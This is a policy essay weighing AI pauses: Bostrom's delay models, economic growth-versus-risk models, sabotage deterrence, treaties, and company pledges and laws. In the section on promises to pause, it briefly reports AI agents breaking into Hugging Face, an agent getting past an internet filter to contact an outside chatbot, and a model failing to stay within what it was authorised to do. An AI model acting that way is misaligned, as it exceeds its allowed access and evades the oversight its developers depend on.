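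| Starting risk | Annual fall in risk | Basic model | 3% discounting | Life twice as good | Reluctance to gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | None | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 29 years | None | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
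| 80% | 1% | 14.3 years | 76 years | 27 years | 32 years |

Discounting future years greatly reduces the value of a much longer life. At a 3% annual rate, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 years today, and 40 years are worth about 18. This lowers the limit in the now-or-never case from 97% to 44%. The 97% figure holds only if people care as much about a year in the thirtieth century as about next year.

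The delays also leave a lot of risk in place. With all three refinements, a starting risk of 50% that falls by a tenth each year would still be about 21% at launch.

Bostrom's death rate also overstates the harm of waiting. A constant 2.5% a year gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but most deaths come late in life, and only about 0.75% of people will die in the coming year. At a risk of 20%, his rate raises the break-even cut in risk from about 0.6 percentage points to 1.9. Using 0.75% in his formula raises the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year from eight months to about 11 years. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because today's population would die at a higher rate as it aged. This correction still changes that row of the table more than any of his refinements.

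### A late pause

Researchers may learn more about safety in a month with a dangerous system than in a year without one. Bostrom therefore splits the time before large-scale deployment into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until developers can build AGI, and Phase 2 is any deliberate pause between that point and deployment. In one of his scenarios, risk falls at 70% a year for the first 0.3 years of Phase 2, at 25% for the next year, at 5% for the following five years and at 2% after that.

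If AGI were available today, the best pause in this scenario would be 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5%, 1.3 years for 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80%. Each pause ends exactly when progress slows. A pause of 1.3 years would reduce a 50% risk to about 26%. Launching would then be the best choice in the model if nothing matters except the life expectancy of people alive now, though few people would call a one-in-four chance of extinction acceptable.

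When Bostrom also lets society shorten Phase 1, the best plan in his model is often to hurry. He sums up the approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, where AGI would normally arrive in five years and the starting risk is 20%, the best plan is to build it immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule.

That advice counts against a compute cap or an early moratorium, which would lengthen Phase 1. It fits better with Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days after each new model, which is close to the 3.6-month pause. But nobody has measured the rate of safety progress in either phase. The plan also depends on developers stopping at the end, when the commercial and military rewards for carrying on would be greatest. If they hurried through Phase 1 and then skipped the pause, they would take on the higher risk without doing the extra safety research.

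Safety tests can make a pause more useful. In another version of Bostrom's model, nobody knows the initial risk, and a system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. Developers launch sooner after passes and later after failures. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly raises the risk. These results favour a licence that depends on evidence over a moratorium with a fixed end date, though Bostrom notes that tests help only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

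The best length for a pause also depends on the death rate during it. If effective anti-ageing treatments arrived without superintelligence, far fewer people would die during a pause. In the scenario with a 50% risk, the best pause would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to about 15 with a discount rate of 1.5%. If near-AGI systems made the world more dangerous and doubled the death rate, the best pause for a 20% risk would shrink from 1.3 years to under seven months.

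### Counting people not yet born

Two decades earlier, Bostrom reached nearly the opposite conclusion by counting future people. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, could support at least 10^23 people at a time, so each second of delay in settling it would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. These losses are a reason to hurry, but extinction would lose all the potential lives. Because galaxies last for billions of years, a delay of 10 million years would use up at most about 1% of the available time. Bostrom concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

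The two papers are consistent. The 2003 paper noted that someone who cares only about existing people should put more weight on speed, because those people have to live long enough to benefit. The 2026 paper analyzes that case and leaves future generations for later work.

The 2003 argument needs a qualification, because other disasters could end humanity during a delay. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* points out that superintelligence might reduce the danger from engineered pathogens or other advanced technologies. Delaying it would then lower the total risk only if the risk from AI is high compared with the others. Binder (2021) models this trade-off mathematically in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent. He also warns that selfish actors would accept more risk, so giving them better safety techniques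 might sometimes just lead them to launch sooner.

The same break-even rule applies here if m is the annual chance that something else destroys humanity. The table shows what a year's delay must achieve when p is 20%.

| Who counts, and what waiting costs | Necessary cut in p (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| People alive now, with 0.75% dying each year | 0.6 |
| People alive now, with Bostrom's 2.5% dying each year | 1.9 |
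| The same 2.5%, but a life expectancy of only 60 years after launch | 0.3 |
| All future generations, with a 0.1% annual risk of extinction from other causes | 0.08 |
| All future generations, with no other risk of extinction | Under 0.0000001 |

People who agree on every fact could therefore disagree by a factor of millions about how much safety a year of delay must add to be worthwhile. Most people probably fall somewhere in between, since they care about their grandchildren's world but don't value a trillion possible strangers as highly as their own family.

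A commenter on an internet forum where Bostrom had posted his paper proposed testing this middle position by supposing that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk of extinction starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch in the basic model is after about 9 years, when the risk is 32% and people can expect 774 more years of life. If they accept 10% less, they can wait about 22 years, which halves the risk to 16%.

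### Growth against survival

Economists had studied the same problem with money in place of lifespan. Bostrom cites several papers by Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones imagines a technology that makes people richer every year but has a constant annual chance of killing them all. Society must decide how many years to run it before switching it off.

Let g be the annual growth rate, δ the annual risk of extinction and T the number of years. If people consume c today, they consume c × e^(gT) at the end and have a probability e^(−δT) of being alive to enjoy it. With u as the value they get from consumption, society chooses T to maximise:

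e^(−δT) × u(c × e^(gT))

One more year of AI adds g to people's incomes but has a chance δ of taking away something worth v. The best time to stop is when the gain equals the expected loss, g = δ × v, which means v = g/δ. Here v is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, or u(c) ÷ (c × u′(c)), where u(c) is the utility of consuming c and u′(c) is the extra utility per unit of additional consumption.

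Suppose growth is 10% a year, the risk of extinction is 1% a year and a year of life is currently worth six years of consumption (v = 6). Society should stop when v reaches 10. How long that takes depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value. If each doubling of income is equally welcome (logarithmic utility), it takes 40 years, by which time the total risk of extinction is 33% and people, if they survive, are about 55 times as rich. If extra income loses its value faster (a curvature of 2 in the standard formula, compared with 1 for the logarithm), society should stop after four and a half years, with incomes up 57% and a total risk of about 4%.

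Jones's earlier paper *Life and Growth* (2016) explains why. As people get richer, additional purchases matter less to them and staying alive matters more, so a rich society may sensibly give up growth for safety. With a curvature of 2, doubling income raises v from 6 to 13. This suggests that if AI offers only more goods, rich countries should be more cautious about it than poor ones.

Jones also found that people should tolerate much more risk if AI lengthens lives, because the value of additional years of health falls more slowly than the value of additional goods, such as cars. That brings his results closer to Bostrom's. The case for hurrying is therefore mainly medical. A restriction that left medical AI alone, as MIRI's draft treaty tries to do, would give up less of this benefit than one that stopped all large training runs.

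### Häggström and the forum critics

In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström objects most strongly to what Bostrom chose to study. Häggström is a Swedish mathematician who counts Bostrom among the biggest influences on his thinking about AI. He argues that a paper that ignores future generations can still encourage policymakers to rush, while a disclaimer lets its author deny recommending anything. Bostrom does say in the paper that it supports no particular policy. But its surgery comparison and nautical motto are much easier to remember than the disclaimer, so Häggström's worry is reasonable.

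Häggström also doubts that the model reflects what people want. He expects that most people would refuse a thousand years of life if it came with even a 1% risk of killing everyone. Overriding them on the grounds that they misunderstand their own interests would be paternalism. He thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence, and notes that Bostrom does not mention consent. The Future of Life Institute's poll suggests that most Americans would not yet consent. Consent doesn't completely settle the matter, though, because a majority of healthy people could vote for a delay that deprives dying people of their only chance of survival.

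Several forum commenters also objected to leaving out the unborn. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the narrow view as the whole of ethics, but that it deserves study as part of a more complicated position. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on the distant future. His critics answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any will exist.

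One commenter compared the 97% limit with a plan to kill 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Both give the same average life expectancy, but the plan would leave survivors who could rebuild. Bostrom replied that his simple case shows only when life expectancy rises, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He also argued that killing people may be morally different from letting a technology develop, and that the plan would produce extremely unequal outcomes. These are fair objections to the plan, but they don't make the original gamble more attractive.

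Other critics questioned the range of futures in the model. It has no outcome worse than death, such as a permanent dictatorship run by whoever controls the AI. It also gives no probability to longer lives without superintelligence, although the paper says that a breakthrough in anti-ageing medicine could justify a much longer delay. Bostrom agreed that anti-ageing research would help, but said progress had been slow and that very few people use cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival. Leaving out longer lives without superintelligence is a serious gap in the tables, because the main reason for hurrying is that people now alive have no other way to avoid dying within a few decades.

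### How a pause can do net harm

A pause that looks worthwhile in a model may still go wrong. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways this could happen, including rules that add paperwork without reducing danger, work that moves to less careful countries, and exemptions that push AI into secret military projects. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. One forum critic dismissed most of the list as straw men and thought the objection about pausing too early fit 2023 better than 2026. That seems right, given what agents did in July.

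*Hardware overhang* is the build-up of unused computing power during a pause. Suppose a government forbids larger training runs for two years, but companies keep buying chips and researchers keep finding training methods that need less compute. If the stock of chips doubles each year and the compute needed to train a given model falls to a third each year, developers will have 36 times as much effective compute (4 × 9) when the pause ends. Without the pause, they would have scaled up in steps and learned from the failures of the models in between. Bostrom warns that the sudden jump could be more dangerous than steady progress. In an extreme case, the pause might last until a dangerous model could run on home computers, and no government could control it.

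The size of the overhang depends on how governments design the pause. At the same rates, a 90-day wait would allow a jump of only about 1.6 times. A chip production moratorium would prevent most of the hardware build-up, and restrictions on research would slow the improvement in methods, but both would do more harm to people with no interest in frontier AI. A government could also raise the limit gradually after a pause. Companies might buy fewer chips if they expected a long ban on large training runs, though many would still want chips to run existing models. Overhang is therefore a good argument against a pause that limits only training and ends suddenly, but a weaker one against pauses in general.

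A temporary pause might also become permanent. Bostrom suggests that the people in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer another delay. Suppose a one-year pause has a 5% chance of never ending. With a risk of 20% and Bostrom's lifespans, that chance harms existing people as much as adding about 3.9 points to p, so the pause would have to cut the risk by roughly 4.5 points, instead of 0.6, to be worthwhile. Caring about future generations doesn't remove this problem. The 2003 paper counts anything that permanently and drastically limits humanity's potential as an existential disaster, even if everyone survives, and a permanent ban might qualify.

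These dangers vary with who imposes the pause. A company that is ahead of its rivals can spend its lead time on extra safety work. This pause needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive but notes that current leads are too small to allow much of this. A government moratorium can last longer, but is more likely to become rigid or to leave military projects untouched. An international prohibition could cover those projects if inspectors could verify it, but if the ban turned out to be a mistake, development could not continue anywhere else. He sees more promise in a limited agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle.

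## Are restrictions less harmful than strikes and sabotage?

A government that fears a rival's AI project could also attack it. Sabotage requires no treaty or inspectors, and it leaves the attacker's own hospitals, universities and start-ups free to use AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that powerful states will sabotage threatening AI projects whether or not anyone recommends it. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran Scale AI, which prepares training data, when the paper was published.

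### Deterrence by sabotage

*Deterrence* means discouraging an action by making its expected consequences too severe. During the Cold War, neither superpower dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other would have destroyed it in return, a stand-off known as *mutual assured destruction*. Hendrycks and his co-authors call their version *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM.

The argument for deterrence by sabotage starts from the fear that a state with the only superintelligence could invent weapons that overcame its rivals' nuclear forces. If that state lost control of its AI, the AI would threaten everyone. Either outcome would endanger its rivals' survival, so they would rather disable the project than wait. Large AI projects are also easy to damage and very expensive to protect. A state that understood this would expect rivals to disable its project before it was finished, so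 it would have little reason to race for a monopoly.

The attacks could escalate from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes are probably unnecessary. They doubt that voluntary pauses would work, because armies want the abilities that would trigger a pause and each side would suspect the other of carrying on in secret. They write that "without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged."

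"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes ways to make a stand-off in which states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects safer. Governments would tell one another what would provoke an attack, build large data centres far from cities, let inspectors confirm which ones only serve ordinary customers, and avoid fortifying their AI projects. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar vulnerability in 1972, when they agreed to limit their defences against nuclear missiles.

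That last recommendation has a drawback. As Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, someone who favoured this stand-off would advise American developers against the highest level of cybersecurity. But it's hard to design security that only Chinese intelligence can breach. Weak security also helps criminals, and Hendrycks and colleagues want model weights better protected from terrorists.

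### Three premises

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, divides the argument into three premises and estimates the probability of each, given that the previous ones are true. He assumes that the United States is ahead in AI and that China attacks, although he thinks Russia might have more reason to attack because it can't compete.

| Premise | Delaney's estimate | A reason to believe it | A reason to doubt it |
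|---|---|---|---|
| China expects a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | 70% | Automated research could turn a small lead into a huge one | Even a superintelligence might fail to disable every nuclear weapon |
| China attacks and delays American AI by at least six months | 60% | It could not trust American promises of restraint | It would fear retaliation |
| The United States backs down | 60% | Americans care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China | Leaders might think China was bluffing, or refuse to look weak |

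Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25% chance that the stand-off slows AI development by at least six months. The same figures imply a 42% chance that China attacks, and about a 17% chance that it attacks and the United States does not back down. So for every three times the plan worked, there would be two in which one nuclear power had attacked another's AI industry and failed to stop it. Delaney doesn't estimate how many of those confrontations would become wars.

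Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, is among the sceptics. He and Delaney point out that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI, which makes total dominance by either less likely. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that once AI systems do AI research by themselves, a few months could be enough for an unbeatable lead. In November, METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled, which makes this reply more plausible than it was in 2025, although a speed-up of that size is still far from an unbeatable lead.

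Another difficulty is that no obvious event marks the point at which a project becomes intolerable. A country could enlarge its training runs in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest drawing the line at fully automated AI research. They add that a vague line can also deter, since no rival has tried to find out exactly how destructive a cyberattack on American infrastructure would have to be to provoke a nuclear response.

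But a country can cross a vague line by accident, and AI agents make such accidents more likely. OpenAI took about a week to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. If similar agents broke into a Chinese data centre during a crisis, Chinese officials might reasonably conclude that American sabotage had begun.

RAND, a research organisation that often advises the US military, has produced some of the most detailed criticism. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that a state might ignore even a credible threat because it would lose the programme either way, so stopping voluntarily has "essentially the same costs" as suffering an attack.

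Suppose superintelligence is worth 10 to a state, losing the programme leaves it with 0, and sabotage succeeds 80% of the time. If we ignore the money spent on the programme, stopping yields 0 and racing yields 2 on average. To make stopping the better choice, the attacker would have to inflict an extra loss of more than 2.5 whenever its sabotage succeeded, because 80% of 2.5 is 2. The attacker therefore has to threaten something the state values besides the programme, and a policy that began as sabotage of computers becomes a threat to people.

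Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a state that won't stop. That state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and might avoid the riskiest methods. If it fortified its projects and refused all inspection, others would know that its intentions were hostile. These advantages are real but much more modest than preventing superintelligence.

### How much time would strikes buy?

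A published simulation of attacks on AI computing capacity suggests that physical strikes would delay a determined rival, probably by one to five years, but wouldn't stop it. In the simulation, the delay never exceeded three years if the rival was within a year of superintelligence. The rival would replace what it lost, and its researchers would keep finding more efficient ways to train models. Its government could also take over the surviving computers and give them to the leading developer, which in some of the milder scenarios cancelled most of the delay or left that developer better off.

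The simulation assumes that the rival keeps racing whatever the consequences, and it doesn't cover cyberattacks or economic pressure, which might work better or worse. In the simulation, an effective attack was also much harder for China than for the United States. If that result is right, the threat is least credible in the case Delaney analyses, where China is trying to hold back an American lead.

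A delay gained through strikes or sabotage would also help safety less than an equally long delay under an agreement. A country under attack would probably move its AI work into secret military sites, away from outside evaluators, and build weapons to prevent the next attack. During a negotiated pause, researchers in both countries could study how to control AI and share what they found.

### Self-defence and last resort

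Rehman and his co-authors also called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression". They argue that a state seeking total dominance through superintelligence is the aggressor, and that threatening to sabotage its project can be a proportionate response.

International law gives limited support for strikes. The United Nations Charter recognises a right of self-defence if an armed attack occurs. Many lawyers extend that right to an attack that is about to happen, but far fewer extend it to a danger that may appear years later. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor, arguing that Iraq would otherwise have used it to make weapons. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the strike, and Iraq then pursued a bomb in secret with far greater resources.

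The self-defence argument also applies to both sides, which makes it a poor way to keep the peace. If the United States and China are each trying to build superintelligence, each can call the other an aggressor and, under this argument, would be entitled to strike first.

*Just-war theory*, the tradition of moral thought behind much of the law of war, also requires force to be *necessary* and *proportionate*, as does the proportionality test that courts apply. The likely harm to be weighed includes that of a wider war. Force must also be a *last resort*, used only when reasonable alternatives have failed or have no prospect of success.

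It is difficult to show that strikes or sabotage are necessary while other measures remain untried. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend making the AI ecosystem more resilient, which they hope would deter conflict without disrupting American progress. Nobody has shown that either approach would work against a state on the verge of superintelligence. But neither would kill anyone, so a government that attacked without trying them could hardly claim that it had no choice.

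Supporters of sabotage face a dilemma if it must be a last resort. Some critics say that automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before a rival could react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years. That is enough time to organise an attack, but also to negotiate. Because strikes achieve more the earlier they come, a government would also be tempted to attack before trying diplomacy and while its evidence was weakest.

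Proportionality depends on the probability of catastrophe, which people estimate so differently that one government might consider a strike justified while another considers it murder. The harm from the attack would be much more certain than the harm it was meant to prevent. The theory rules out sabotage as a routine policy, but a limited attack might satisfy all of its conditions if a government had strong evidence that a rival was about to release an uncontrollable system and the rival refused all inspection.

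### Who would be hurt

The harm to people depends heavily on how far an attack goes.

| Action | Who is likely to be hurt |
|---|---|
| Spying | Companies that lose secrets, and the public if stolen weights spread |
| Covert sabotage | The developer and its investors, and users of a model that has hidden faults |
| Open cyberattack | Everyone who relies on the same computers or power supply |
| Physical strike | Technicians, guards and builders at the site, as well as users of its services |
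| Wider hostilities | Civilians in both countries and their allies |

Building data centres in remote places would protect their neighbours from an attack, but not their distant users. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, an essay about attacks by private groups, notes that AI developers share data centres and cloud providers with hospitals, emergency services, banks and utilities. An attack by a state would put the same services at risk. For example, an ambulance service could lose its dispatch system because its cloud provider also rented computers to an AI company. Inspections could help an attacker avoid shared sites, but rivals who trusted each other enough to allow inspections might not need to attack.

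A treaty would cause different kinds of harm from strikes and sabotage. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, developers would lose projects, researchers would lose their field, and patients might wait longer for treatments. Scher and colleagues also admit that inspections could leak secrets, that the United States would give up its lead, and that governments could abuse central control over computing. They think liberty would be at greater risk without the agreement, because a handful of people might control the first superintelligence. Governments could remedy some of these losses by paying AI researchers to do other work. As a precedent, the draft cites a centre founded in 1994 that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work.

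Restrictions aren't always less harmful. A covert operation that ruined one training run might cost a company a lot of money and injure nobody, while the draft agreement could restrict research worldwide for decades. But developers would start again, so the saboteur would have to keep attacking, and each attack could provoke retaliation. Strikes can also kill people, which is irreversible, whereas governments can amend or end a treaty.

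### Does a treaty avoid force or only postpone it?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI and one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superintelligence, called for a worldwide limit on training compute in a 2023 article for TIME magazine. To enforce it, he said, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wrote that they should accept some risk of nuclear war if that reduced the risk from large training runs.

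He defended this position in April 2026, arguing that only law, backed by states and enforced everywhere, could prevent extinction. In his view, lawful force differs from other violence because people can predict and avoid it. Just as a taxpayer knows how to stay out of prison, a government would know that it could avoid an attack by not building a secret data centre. If North Korea built one, he argued, the United States and China should tell its leaders that they are terrified, ask them to shut it down and, if diplomacy failed, destroy it with conventional weapons. He doubted that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, but thought fear of a nuclear response should not prevent the strike.

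Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, use milder language. Their coalition would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions. If those failed, countries could turn to other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede ASI [artificial superintelligence] development". They consider worldwide enforcement essential. They estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would gain perhaps a couple of years before someone else did.

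So a treaty of this kind keeps force in reserve, as Hendrycks and colleagues say any treaty must, but it changes when governments would use force and against whom. Under MAIM, the natural targets are the leading AI projects, which belong to the countries best able to retaliate. Under an agreement led by the United States and China, the American and Chinese projects would already have stopped, and most violators would be weaker states that had first had a chance to comply. A war between great powers would be much less likely. If the United States or China cheated, though, the other would face the same choice as without a treaty.

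The treaty would let people keep their AI chips, which would do less harm to ordinary users but could force leaders to decide faster whether to attack. Scher and colleagues concede that a government that broke the agreement could use those chips to move quickly towards superintelligence, leaving others little time to stop it. Without the chips and the factories that make them, it might need a decade or more.

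Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent, and the record is mixed. Yudkowsky notes that many people in the 1940s expected nuclear weapons to spread everywhere unless a world dictatorship prevented it. Instead, inspections and diplomacy helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states to nine. But in 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that did not exist, and hundreds of thousands of people died in the war. North Korea left the non-proliferation treaty the same year and tested a bomb in 2006, but no country attacked it. Enforcement can therefore harm a country that has obeyed the rules and leave alone one that has openly broken them.

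### States that never signed

A treaty normally binds only the states that join it. Critics of Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal asked what would happen if a country such as Uganda stayed outside and trained a large model to find a cure for a disease killing its people. Other governments would order it to stop under rules it had never accepted, and could bomb it if it refused. The critics consider this plainly wrong, even if those governments offered compensation.

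Supporters can answer that people elsewhere never agreed to the risk either, and that a state has no right to endanger the whole world from its own territory. This answer is strong if the project really might produce a superintelligence. If the project has only exceeded the draft agreement's training limit, the answer is weak, because that limit includes a wide safety margin and killing people to enforce the margin would be disproportionate.

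Threats against a nuclear power raise a more practical problem. The critics imagine China ordering the United States to close OpenAI within six months or face air strikes on its data centres. They put the chance that the United States would comply at below 1%, because it would suspect a bluff and fear that giving in once would invite further demands. Instead, it would probably hide its data centres and work faster, with less attention to safety.

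Delaney's 60% chance that the United States would back down seems to contradict this, but he assumes that China has already attacked and shown that it is serious, and that it might restrain its own AI in return. His estimate still looks high if the American public would see the attack as another Pearl Harbor. The gap between the two estimates is a good reason not to base a policy on either.

The critics add that a world frightened enough to risk nuclear war over AI would have better options. It could cut off a defiant country's chip supply, impose sanctions and spend enormous sums on safety research. Scher and colleagues would also offer benefits to countries that joined, including security and access to computers for permitted uses. A coalition that included most of the world's chip suppliers could do much of this without threatening anyone's life, although sanctions can hurt ordinary people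 badly if they last for years.

### Private violence

Yudkowsky wrote his 2026 defence of law after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Such an attack would be wrong even if it worked. It has none of the features that might justify force by a state, since the victim gets no warning, no rule to follow and no hearing.

Yudkowsky argues that violence can't stop AI research and that only a rule that applied to everyone could. If one executive or researcher disappeared, others would take over, and if one company closed, its competitors would buy the chips. He also believes that violence turns the public and politicians against the cause it is meant to serve, and he says that leaders of the movement against superintelligence have begged their supporters to remain peaceful.

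*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* adds that companies under threat would probably cancel outside audits and treat worried employees as security risks. Governments might move decisions about AI into secret meetings. China, which does not tolerate violence by private groups, could refuse to deal with anyone connected to the movement, ending what may be the best hope for an international agreement. Some of these predictions may be exaggerated, but nearly every restriction on AI depends on things that violence would put at risk, such as access for inspectors, protection for whistleblowers and some trust between rival governments.

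## Would audits, liability or voluntary pledges do less harm?

A court that applied a proportionality test to a ban, a licence or a compute cap would ask whether a less restrictive measure would work as well. Existing options include AI companies' promises to hold back dangerous models, American state laws that make developers disclose their safety plans, and lawsuits by people harmed by a model. These measures deprive users of much less than a ban would because developers can usually continue their work, but that also leaves the decision to stop mostly with the developer.

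### Promises to pause

Anthropic made the best-known promise in September 2023, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under such a policy, a company tests its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and holds back a risky model until it has adequate safeguards. Other developers wrote similar policies. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the 2023 version committed Anthropic to define its fourth level of safeguards, including tests for warning signs, before it reached the third. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with third-level safeguards without having published those detailed tests. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that it had changed the system of levels in October 2024.

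A much bigger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Since the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, it may seldom have such a lead. The new policy follows the logic of the race between two developers, in which a developer gets the worst result if it slows down while the other doesn't.

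*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Holden Karnofsky, 2024) defends frequent revision of companies' *if-then commitments*, which set out what a developer will do if a model shows a given ability. Karnofsky compares these commitments to the first version of a software product. He expects them to be vague and poorly justified at first, but argues that waiting for a mature science of AI risk could take decades. He suggests that critics look at how often a company revises its framework and whether it settles the open questions. This advice suits safety tests, which ought to change as researchers learn more, but it is less convincing for a promise to stop, which is worth something only if the company keeps it when stopping is expensive.

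OpenAI has stopped work several times since its agents attacked Hugging Face. In August it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until the 28th, according to its own *Path to Astra* (September 2026). On 20 September an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

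OpenAI does not seem to have published what any of this cost. Its existing products stayed on sale, so the main cost was probably lost sales of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI did hold back, but it did so after its own agents had misbehaved or a test had gone badly, and it decided for itself when it was safe to resume.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic moved the initial training of its next model from November to January and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. Anthropic says no incident prompted this latest delay. It also put off the general release of some new models and the full internal use of another. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. It had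 also fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems and built restricted computing clusters that make its weights harder to steal.

Smaller research projects are continuing during the delay, and Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* notes that Amodei expects them to recover some of the lost time, though far from all of it. Anthropic also kept launching products, announcing Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*.

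No one has published the cost of this delay either, but Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that pauses in training could delay revenue and let competitors get ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in over 80% of the previous quarter's revenue. An earlier draft of the prospectus, quoted in The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, said that staying competitive required a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models.

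Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% in three months. If all of that growth depended on new models and every future model arrived six weeks late, revenue at any later date would be about 16% lower than without the delay. The actual loss would be smaller, because existing models also win new customers and the smaller projects will make up some of the time. The loss so far is probably close to zero, since a model that began training in November would not be on sale yet.

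Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement, according to Tech Trenches. But index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. An earlier decision may have hurt Anthropic more. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up a good part of a several-month lead.

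Tech Trenches also complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The best evidence for this voluntary pause is the company's prospectus, a compulsory disclosure that had already mentioned the delay. Because a false statement there carries legal risk, Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic moved something.

Zvi Mowshowitz read Anthropic's prospectus and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company will let evaluators in but will not otherwise slow down unless the whole industry does. The six-week delay and the 14-day wait suggest that this is slightly too strong. Still, the pauses whose length is known have lasted between two weeks and about four months, which is roughly how far apart the leading developers are. A company can give up its lead on its own, but its rivals would also have to wait for safety research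 to get the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

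The companies have a common interest in one another's safety. Anthropic told investors that a serious accident involving any frontier model could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. An accord can build on that interest, and an outside auditor can make cheating harder to hide. But a company that breaks its word faces no penalty beyond embarrassment, so the temptation to race while others slow down is almost as strong as it would be without an accord. The accord also leaves out Chinese developers.

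### What disclosure laws require

Governor Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 followed. The federal executive order of June 2026 deals with some of the same risks but relies on companies to volunteer.

| Measure | Who is covered | Main duty | Outside audit | Power to block a model |
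|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | Optional | None |
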